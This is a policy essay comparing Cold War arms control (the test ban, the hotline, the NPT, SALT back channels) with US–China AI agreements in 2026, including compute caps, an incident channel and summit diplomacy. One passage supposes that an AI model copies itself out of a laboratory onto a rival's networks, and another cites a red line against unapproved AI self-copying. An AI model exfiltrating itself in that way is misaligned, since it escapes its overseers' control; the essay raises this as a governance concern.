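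Finke, who concentrates on how limits should end, surveyed several treaties, including START and the ABM Treaty, and found that none states when its restrictions would no longer be necessary. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. Omitting those end conditions would be a serious problem for an AI agreement, because under most proposals governments would eventually lift the limits.

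Finke considers several conditions for raising a cap on computation. A fixed date is easy to verify but isn't evidence that AI has become safe. A period without accidents is weak evidence, because the accident record of permitted models reveals little about stronger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Requiring an expert council's approval would tie the cap more closely to the danger, but governments might not accept the council's judgment of which risks matter most.

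Finke therefore recommends signing before anyone has settled the question. The cap would take effect at once and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it in steps. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement for another two years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states agreed to study the problem before deciding on limits, although it required no cuts in the meantime.

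A country could leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. The notice period is shorter than the six months in the ABM Treaty or the two years in the Washington Naval Treaty. Finke includes the clause mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up with its members.

Finke's five years are more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's basic example. The two are not directly comparable because Finke's cap lets companies keep improving their methods, while Gan's pause stops capability research. But if compute keeps growing under the cap, Finke's agreement would face the same pressure as Gan's pause, and its members would probably need to make monitoring much cheaper during the first two years.

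### Whether governments could negotiate faster

AI itself might shorten negotiations by translating drafts, searching for loopholes, and showing each delegation what a proposed limit would mean for its own data centres. The record suggests that this would save months rather than years. After 1974 the SALT II negotiators were waiting for decisions about bombers and cruise missiles that only their leaders could make, and they already had enough people to write clauses.

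AI could help more with verification, because systems that speed up other engineering could also speed up the research that most of Scher and Thiergart's methods still need. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement by almost 13 months, more than any other change in the table. Each government would still have to trust devices that its rival's AI might have helped design, and factories would need time to make thousands of them.

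A crisis could hurry the leaders as well as the engineers. But the negotiators of July 1963 were quick partly because they left out underground tests. AI negotiators in a similar hurry might leave out the research that companies do with their own models in their own data centres. That research would be the hardest part to inspect and, according to METR, is the main reason AI is now moving faster.

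## Whether the small agreements of the 1960s led to strategic limits

The 1963 test ban let both superpowers keep developing nuclear weapons through underground tests, and neither the hotline set up that year nor the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty capped their arsenals. Yet people who want the United States and China to begin with small steps on AI often treat these agreements as groundwork for the strategic limits of 1972. If they are right, the dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could be an important step toward limits on AI. If the 1972 limits had other causes, Washington and Beijing could sign such agreements for years without getting any closer to limiting AI.

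### What the three agreements restrained

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The hotline was meant to reduce such delays. It connected teleprinters in Washington and Moscow by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The memorandum that set up the hotline provided for its use in emergencies, but did not define an emergency or require either leader to warn the other of anything.

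American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used it to tell Kosygin that the American aircraft taking off in the Mediterranean were going to help the ship. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria. The hotline made both messages faster and clearer, but it did not stop either government from doing anything.

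The test ban did restrain some testing, because neither country tested above ground again. The table uses the Arms Control Association's tally to compare nuclear testing before and after the end of 1962, the year of both countries' last atmospheric tests.

| | Tests to the end of 1962 | Of which underground | Tests from 1963 on, all underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 85 | 730 |
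| Soviet Union | 221 | 2 | 494 |

The later total is higher partly because it covers more years. Over equal nine-year periods, the US total rose from 257 tests in 1954–1962 to 365 in 1964–1972, while the Soviet total fell from 213 to 157. Moving tests underground did not prevent large explosions. In November 1971, six months before the ABM Treaty, the United States tested a missile-defence warhead of nearly five megatons beneath an Alaskan island.

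The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was more successful as a public health measure than as a limit on arms. Radioactive carbon in the northern atmosphere had roughly doubled by 1963 and then began to fall. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries other than the superpowers. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection by the IAEA, while states that already had them promised not to share them. Only Article VI concerned the superpowers' own arsenals, obliging them to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. In Asterisk magazine, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, notes that this pledge had no timeline and that the two countries still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at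 each other when the Cold War ended.

### The military's price for the test ban

The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to support the test ban in 1963 on four conditions, known as safeguards:

1. The United States would carry out a large and continuing programme of underground tests.
2. It would maintain modern weapons laboratories and keep good scientists in them.
3. It would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
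4. It would improve its ability to detect Soviet tests and monitor Soviet nuclear activity.

Kennedy gave the Senate these assurances in writing that September, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The first safeguard helps to explain why the number of American tests rose, since senators were approving the ban together with a promise of more underground testing.

The other safeguards are easier to defend. A country that is ready to resume testing gives its rival a reason to comply, and better detection makes further limits possible. But the safeguards also gave the laboratories and the armed forces a strong interest in underground testing, and the superpowers never agreed to ban it during the Cold War.

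### The case that they prepared the ground

The talks of the early 1960s gave the United States people and offices that later worked on SALT. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, during the test-ban talks, and the agency's director led the American SALT delegation in 1969. Another American delegate, Harold Brown, had been a scientific adviser at the 1958 test-ban conference.

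Relations also became calmer. Between the test ban and the opening of SALT, the superpowers had no direct confrontation as dangerous as those over Berlin and Cuba. The Non-Proliferation Treaty eased one of Moscow's main fears, that West Germany would get access to nuclear weapons through NATO. West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November 1969, eleven days after SALT opened.

The strongest link is Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The drafts that Washington and Moscow presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons demanded an obligation in the body of the treaty, and the superpowers added one. When the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, Johnson announced at the ceremony that the Soviet Union had agreed to talks on strategic weapons. The preambles of both 1972 strategic arms agreements refer to the parties'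 obligations under Article VI.

### The case that they did not

Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic forces in January 1964, five months after the test ban was signed, but Moscow refused. Its refusal so soon after an agreement suggests that a lack of mutual trust was not the main obstacle. The SALT talks began more than six years after the test ban, and the Soviet stockpile more than doubled in the first five of those years.

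By the time of SALT, the Soviet Union had matched the United States in land-based missiles, and satellites could count them. These two developments explain the timing of SALT fairly well without reference to the hotline or the test ban.

The experience diplomats gained was also less useful than it sounds, at least on the Soviet side. Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, specialized in German affairs, and his civilian colleagues knew little about their own country's missiles. The delegation's senior general, Nikolai Ogarkov, once took an American aside and asked that the Americans not discuss Soviet weapons in such detail in front of Soviet civilians.

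The test ban may even have made further limits harder to get. Much of the public opposition to testing came from fear of fallout. When the fallout diminished, the protest movements in the United States and Britain shrank, and few voters worried about underground tests in Nevada. Governments that wanted to keep testing therefore faced less public pressure to stop than they had before the treaty.

### What the documents support

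On 15 July 1963, Kennedy cabled Averell Harriman, his test-ban negotiator in Moscow, asking him to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent China's development of nuclear weapons, or would accept American action to do so. Khrushchev showed no interest. Kennedy evidently wanted the test ban partly to hold back new nuclear powers, but the cable provides little evidence of whether he expected the ban to lead to limits on American forces.

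Kosygin's objections in 1967 are more direct evidence about strategic limits. They concerned offensive weapons and the Vietnam War, and another small agreement would not have settled either issue.

The evidence that the Non-Proliferation Treaty led to strategic limits is stronger. Washington had already proposed strategic talks in December 1966, so the idea did not come from the treaty. But on 27 June 1968, four days before the signing ceremony, Gromyko publicly declared that Moscow was ready for them. The superpowers were about to ask every other country to give up the bomb, so both had a reason to show some willingness to limit their own arsenals. The treaty therefore probably helped set the date. It is much harder to say whether it changed the Soviet decision, because the Soviet missile force was catching up in the same period and outsiders have seen little of what the Politburo discussed.

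In one case, the strategic talks clearly led to a smaller agreement, rather than the reverse. In September 1971 the SALT negotiators produced a separate agreement on nuclear accidents. It required each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war, and to give advance notice of some missile launches. The superpowers had already had a hotline for eight years without agreeing on what they had to report.

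The small agreements did lead to stronger rules, but mostly on the same subjects. The test ban led to a limit on the size of underground tests in 1974 and to a comprehensive ban in 1996, which has still not entered into force. Robichaud describes the early Non-Proliferation Treaty as a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Governments strengthened it with export controls after India's nuclear test in 1974, and with more intrusive inspections after they discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. He concludes that people should not despair if the first rules for AI look weak. That is fair for rules on the spread of a technology, but the stronger rules still did not limit how many weapons the superpowers could have.

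On this evidence, the agreements of the 1960s probably made SALT easier to start and conduct once both governments wanted limits, but are unlikely to be the reason they wanted them. This doesn't weaken MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal for technical exchanges, which they would value even if no further agreement followed. It does give reason to doubt that exchanges on AI testing would develop into a cap on compute without some other change, such as a smaller capability gap, better verification or much greater fear of the technology.

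### Two powers first, then everyone else

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the test ban in Moscow and then invited other countries to sign. More than a hundred did so within months. Britain took part because it had nuclear weapons, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had pressed Kennedy to keep trying when the talks were stuck. France and China, the most important of the other countries, did not sign. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

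Washington and Moscow had to make more concessions to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it was useless without other countries' signatures. They jointly chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva and settled the central clauses between themselves, but the other members won changes, including Article VI and a firmer right to civilian nuclear technology. Robichaud argues that the treaty worked because many other things supported it. The superpowers protected allies that went without the bomb and pressured those that hesitated, suppliers agreed on export rules, and governments threatened sanctions against violators. Most countries also came to see little use in nuclear weapons.

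This suggests that a worldwide AI agreement could begin with a text from Washington and Beijing, as MIRI's draft and Plan A both assume. Two governments can bargain faster than a hundred, and no limit on frontier AI would achieve much without these two. But they would need the cooperation of the countries that make chips and chip-making machines, and those countries could ask for something in return. Access to advanced AI services might serve as an incentive, as civilian reactors did in 1968. Protection would be harder to offer. An American ally could give up the bomb because the United States promised to defend it with nuclear weapons, but it is not obvious what promise would persuade a country to give up frontier AI.

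Britain is trying the opposite order. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI and called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
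- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these sets a ceiling on compute or capability. The third would be a form of verification, but it would apply to companies, whereas Cold War inspections applied to governments. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

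In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski thinks Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs the United States and China to take part. That will be difficult. Eleven days before Burnham spoke, Trump had rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Britain has no frontier developer comparable to the American and Chinese ones, so it cannot claim the place in negotiations that its nuclear weapons gave it in 1963. But it has people who know how to test AI models, and its institute and American officials have already tested a leading Chinese model together. If Washington and Beijing ever want common tests, Britain could have a draft ready. That would be a smaller achievement than a compact, but more useful than another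 statement of principles.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The United States and China made their first joint commitment in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It covers only the decision itself and leaves open whether AI may analyse attack warnings, recommend a response or choose targets, any of which could shape what a leader decides.

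The next commitments came in September 2026. Before the summit, both sides had treated calls to slow AI development as a trick. Trump called fears of extinction a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials on 20 September and that the proposal left out chip export controls. Within a week both governments had announced the alert system and a dialogue on AI.

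*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are almost the same. In both, the dialogue exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two countries agree to establish a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

The White House and Chinese versions differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use that term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese version uses only "AI" (Xinhua, 2026, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*). The difference is trivial for a dialogue but would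 be serious in a treaty, where a limit on superintelligence could apply to a system that does not exist yet or to every chatbot in use.

Neither text mentions the pace of AI development. That month Amodei had announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also scaled back some of its development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The governments did not adopt either step. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they see AI as so valuable for global competition that it is very hard for them to take aggressive action together.

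Like the 1963 hotline, the incident channel has no specified triggers. Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. This vagueness matters more for AI. In 1967 Johnson could see that American planes flying toward a war might alarm Moscow. An official who learns that a model has copied itself out of a laboratory may not know whether it has reached the rival's networks, and may not want to admit that it escaped.

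Bessent described a fuller agenda for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Singer had proposed something similar before the first summit of the year. It is unclear whether the session planned for November took place.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told an American television channel that they had also agreed on military uses of AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement in several ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major military operation should start without a human. The first version could apply to a drone that picks its own target or software that blocks an intruder. The last applies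 only to starting a large operation, a decision governments are unlikely to leave to a machine.

The Chinese account does not make clear which version the leaders meant. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own remark and does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Beijing may have accepted the commitment and chosen not to publicise it, or Bessent may have made a general statement more specific. Until both governments publish the same wording, neither can easily accuse the other of breaking the commitment.

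| Commitment | Does it limit anything? | Can a rival check it? | Does it create a body that could do more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Yes, it rules out leaving the launch decision to AI | No | No |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | No | There is nothing to check | Yes, though the body has no stated power to decide anything |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | No, and neither text requires a report | Only if the rival detects the incident itself | Possibly, once the governments staff it |
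| Humans in major military actions, November 2026, as Bessent describes it | Yes, but the scope is uncertain | No | No |

Some current AI commitments set limits that cannot be checked, and the arrangements that could grow do not limit anything yet. The 1963 test ban was stronger than all of them because it prohibited tests that both governments were conducting, and each could detect the other's violations.

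At the September summit, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude, as soon as possible, a memorandum on communication in ordinary military crises. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". In November the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what Chinese officials call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The phrase covers trade, drugs and Taiwan as well as security, so it is much broader than what arms controllers mean by strategic stability.

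Washington has kept competing in the areas these agreements leave out. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead. The agreements permit this, so it is not bad faith, but it shows that a small agreement can coexist with a faster race. Kennedy likewise combined the test ban with a promise of more underground tests.

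### Signs of a first step

The most obvious improvement to the AI channel would be a list of reportable incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on one for nuclear accidents until 1971. A similar list for AI would make the channel more useful, but it would not show that limits were coming. It would be more revealing if the American or Chinese government reported an accident that the other could not have discovered, because it would have accepted embarrassment, and perhaps some risk, for the sake of the arrangement.

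The dialogue would look more like preparation for limits if officials began to exchange the facts a limit would need, such as the number of large data centres in each country or the size of planned training runs. They could discuss testing methods indefinitely without raising either subject. Regular meetings of technical staff between summits would also be encouraging, especially if they continued during a dispute over Taiwan or chips.

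A joint text that sets a date for talks would be better evidence than separate announcements. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed the superpowers to negotiate but set no deadline, so almost anything they did afterwards could pass for compliance. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they publish a common statement on military AI there, it will at least show what they agreed in Shenzhen. A promise to begin talks on training limits by a particular month would be much stronger evidence.

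Each government's promises to its own armed forces and companies will also be worth watching. The safeguards of 1963 were public, and anyone who read them could have predicted that underground testing would grow. If Washington or Beijing wins domestic support for an AI agreement by expanding research that the agreement doesn't cover, the agreement will probably redirect the competition more than slow it.

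The clearest sign that the dialogue or the incident channel had become a substitute for limits would be a leader citing it as a reason not to discuss them. Falling public concern after a summit would be a weaker sign, given that the protest movements faded after 1963. The channel's survival would be little evidence either way, since the hotline has outlasted every treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces.

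## Leaders' summits and secret channels

The hotline connected Washington and Moscow for emergencies. The most important connection for SALT I was Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, who met Kissinger privately at the White House while the official delegations negotiated in Helsinki and Vienna. Diplomats call this a back channel, a secret line between leaders or their trusted agents that runs alongside the official negotiation. In 1971 Kissinger and Dobrynin took a little over four months to settle a question that the delegations had failed to settle in more than a year.

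### What a delegation cannot do

A delegation works from instructions that several ministries have approved. If the defence ministry insists on a clause, the diplomat cannot give it up, but a president can overrule the ministry. A president can also bargain across subjects, whereas an arms control delegation cannot offer concessions on Berlin or trade.

Secrecy also lets governments try out a concession without committing to it. If an American delegation had proposed a new limit in Vienna, the limit would have become the official American position. Congress and the allies would have heard about it, and Moscow could have taken it as a starting point and asked for more. But when Kissinger privately mentioned an idea to Dobrynin, either government could later deny having considered it.

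These powers are also dangerous. A leader may overrule a ministry that had a good reason for its clause, and a negotiator who consults nobody may not know that reason.

### How the channel broke the SALT deadlock

In December 1970 the Soviet delegation proposed a treaty on missile defence alone. Washington refused because it wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force, and missile defence was the best thing it had to trade. Neither delegation had authority to change its government's position.

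On 9 January 1971 Kissinger proposed to Dobrynin, as a compromise, that the two governments write a full treaty on missile defence and, at the same time, agree on a simpler freeze on offensive missiles. Moscow wanted to finish the defence treaty before discussing a freeze, so the two men spent much of the spring negotiating the order. Soviet replies were slow until after the Communist Party congress in March and April, which strengthened Brezhnev's position. Kissinger was also pressing Moscow for an agreement on access to West Berlin, and he suggested to Dobrynin that progress on one subject would help the other.

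On 20 May the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on a treaty limiting missile defences and would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons alongside it. The statement contained no numbers and settled only what the agreements would cover. The delegations needed another year to write them.

The leaders took over again near the end. In April 1972 Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow, where Brezhnev accepted that the freeze would include submarine missiles. A month later Nixon arrived for the summit with several points still open, including how much the Soviet Union could enlarge its silos and which old submarines it had to retire in exchange for new ones. Kissinger bargained late into the night with Gromyko and Leonid Smirnov, who oversaw the Soviet arms industry. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreements on 26 May.

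### What the secrecy cost

Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation and later wrote the memoir *Doubletalk*, learned of the May 1971 deal the day before the announcement. Earlier that month his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, had raised some of the same ideas with him in Vienna, and Smith reported them to Washington without knowing that Kissinger was already bargaining over them. The Soviet side had an advantage because the officials in Moscow who instructed Semenov knew what the White House had offered, while Smith did not.

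Secrecy also led to a mistake over submarines. When Dobrynin asked whether the freeze would cover submarine missiles, Kissinger said the United States could accept it either way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would not have said that, because the Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly. After the announcement, Washington decided that it wanted the missiles included, and Moscow replied that the May understanding did not require this. The disagreement lasted almost a year, until Brezhnev agreed to include them on terms that let the Soviet submarine fleet keep growing.

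In Moscow, Nixon and Kissinger settled technical points while most of the American experts were in Helsinki. Only a Soviet interpreter was present at Nixon's first private talk with Brezhnev. Senator Jackson, who had already attacked the unequal ceilings, charged in 1974 that Kissinger had secretly allowed the Soviet Union 70 additional submarine missiles. Kissinger denied it, but the private dealings made the charge easier to believe. Some of the blame fell on people who had not set the terms. The White House removed the delegation's senior military officer at Jackson's urging and cut the arms control agency's budget by about a third.

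Without the channel, the delegations might still have reached the SALT I compromise a little later, because by 1971 Nixon needed a foreign policy success and Moscow wanted to stop the American missile defence. Semenov's approach to Smith suggests that they were close. The channel probably saved months, but some of that time was lost again over submarines.

### Other summits and envoys

| Case | Who bargained | What they had beforehand | Result |
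|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, 1963 | Averell Harriman, for Kennedy, with Khrushchev and Gromyko | Nearly five years of test-ban talks | A treaty in 12 days |
| Vladivostok, 1974 | Ford and Brezhnev | Figures that Kissinger had discussed in Moscow a month earlier | Equal ceilings, but no treaty until 1979 |
| Moscow, 1977 | Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Brezhnev | A new American plan for deep cuts | Soviet refusal |
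| Jura mountains, 1982 | The negotiators Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky | A formula of their own | Both capitals rejected it |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev | Very little agreed text | No agreement, but figures that later treaties used |

Harriman had been the wartime ambassador in Moscow and had Kennedy's complete confidence. Kennedy read Harriman's cables himself and let only a handful of officials see them, and no military officer sat on the delegation. This resembled Kissinger's method, but it helped that Harriman was finishing a text that specialists on both sides already understood, and that Kennedy afterwards won the Joint Chiefs' support by accepting their safeguards.

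Norman Cousins, a private citizen who edited the magazine *Saturday Review*, had also prepared the way. He visited Khrushchev in April 1963 with Kennedy's encouragement and told him that the quarrel over how many inspections Washington would accept came from an honest misunderstanding. If an official had said the same, Khrushchev might have heard it as a new bargaining position.

At Vladivostok, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the main numerical limits, including a cap of 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles for each side. Within weeks, their governments disagreed over whether a clause on missiles carried by aircraft covered cruise missiles. They had not resolved the dispute when Ford left office.

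President Carter sent Vance to Moscow in March 1977 with a plan to cut the ceiling of 2,400 agreed at Vladivostok to between 1,800 and 2,000 and to halve the number of the largest Soviet missiles. The plan was arguably better than the Vladivostok terms. But Brezhnev had overruled his defence minister to get those terms, and Carter had described his aims in public before Vance arrived. Brezhnev rejected the plan without a counter-offer, and Gromyko attacked it at a press conference.

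Nitze and Kvitsinsky had the opposite problem. Their 1982 proposal on medium-range missiles was deniable, as such ideas should be, but neither man had his leader's backing. They worked it out that July on a walk in the mountains near Geneva, without permission from either government. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II, a fast missile that Soviet generals particularly feared. The Pentagon objected to keeping only slow cruise missiles against fast Soviet ones. By September both governments had rejected the proposal.

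At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons within ten years, a step no delegation could have discussed. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile defence research to laboratories. By then, however, a group led by Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, had worked overnight and agreed on 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers a side, which became the limits in START I.

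Leaders can also wreck talks through pride. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* cites the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's argument about the failed Paris summit of 1960, that Khrushchev would have pursued better relations even after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane if Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted American surveillance. ChinaTalk suggests that Washington might now offer Beijing prestige, such as high-level scientific exchanges, in return for accepting export controls. That probably overestimates what prestige can achieve. Brezhnev valued American recognition of Soviet equality, but he also got a halt to American missile defence.

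In the successful cases, a leader wanted the agreement and specialists had already narrowed down the text or figures. Vance had a president's authority, but his plan was new to Moscow. Nitze brought a careful formula without any authority behind it. Reykjavik produced results once specialists could work from what the leaders had been willing to consider. Five or six cases are too few to prove a rule, and historians know much less about private approaches that failed early.

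### How Washington and Beijing conduct AI talks

| Date | Place | Who led | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department; Yang Tao of China's foreign ministry | An exchange of views, with no second round |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | A decision to open a dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Treasury Secretary Bessent; Vice Premier He Lifeng | AI talks during trade negotiations |
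| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | An understanding on humans in military decisions, as Bessent describes it |
| Mid-December 2026 | Miami | Trump and Xi expected | – |

The Geneva meeting failed partly because the delegations did not match. Singer describes American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats. The leaders could have fixed this with one instruction to each delegation, but AI was not important enough to either of them at the time.

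In 2026 the two governments avoided the mismatch by assigning AI to officials who were already meeting. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) lists He, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, at the New York talks, which were mainly about trade. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The talks were the eighth round of those consultations, so the officials knew each other far better than the delegates in Geneva had.

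The arrangement makes it easy to link issues, because the officials in the AI talks also handle tariffs and investment. In September Washington chose to leave chip export controls out of those talks, which protected the incident channel from a much harder dispute. That choice may not last; the Heritage Foundation (2026) notes that Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and that a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion in September. Kissinger worried West Germany when he linked Berlin to missiles, and an AI deal that involved Taiwan would alarm Taipei far more.

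The Treasury's lead also has a weakness, because its officials do not test AI models or command forces that use them. The Commerce Department, which runs the American testing centre and the chip controls, has its own views. AsiaOne reports that Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions before playing them down in November. If Bessent promised He Lifeng something that Commerce thought unwise, Washington could repeat the mistake it made over submarines.

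### The November round

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue due in November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes found no separate date for a session. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round as scheduled for November.

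Officials may have held the round in Shenzhen without calling it that. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported beforehand that the Americans planned to consult the Chinese there on alerts and model testing. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. If officials did hold a separate session, they published nothing by which to judge it.

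Beijing may have wanted more from the November talks than Washington did. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in the next round. The commentary suggests that they define which risks count as severe, settle which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. It also proposes consequences for a government that fails to report, which would make reporting through the incident channel more like a treaty obligation.

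An anonymous source in a state-linked commentary is weak evidence of a negotiating position, but it may be a way of floating one. Beijing can watch the American reaction and disown the idea if it is unwelcome. Kissinger could do the same with a remark to Dobrynin, though their channel was secret and the commentary is public.

### Unofficial talks

Track two meetings have continued when official diplomacy has paused. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a series on AI and national security in 2019. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. They proposed red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, including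 that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Yuyuan Tantian interviewed central participants in such talks, a former OpenAI engineer and the California state senator Jerry McNerney, and found that the prospects for cooperation had improved over the previous few months. McNerney suggested that California could build trust with China first, while the federal government moved more slowly. California can exchange information about its own rules, but it cannot make commitments about American military AI or chip exports.

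The Pugwash meetings of the 1960s introduced Soviet scientists to the argument against missile defence several years before their government had a use for it. AI scientists can similarly agree on definitions and tests that officials may later adopt. But their meetings are a poor substitute for a back channel, because a professor who returns to Beijing with a good idea still needs someone who can take it to Xi.

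### Speed and durability

The best argument for negotiating through leaders is how much changed in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue in May and announced an incident channel in September, after more than two years in which lower officials had not arranged a second meeting. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough in September, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Frontier AI is also developing too fast for negotiators who need several rounds to settle an agenda.

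But the deals are vague, which may be why they were reached quickly. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity" because Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, and their accounts of stability differed. Even definite promises have been hard to keep. ABC News' *Fulfilling earlier US-China agreements is a work in progress* (2026) found uneven progress by September on the trade commitments made in May, and purchases of farm goods are much easier to check than restraint in AI.

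The two leaders also disagree in public about whether limits are desirable. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times). In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that its harmful elements need careful management (EconoTimes). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the September agreement, a Chinese spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

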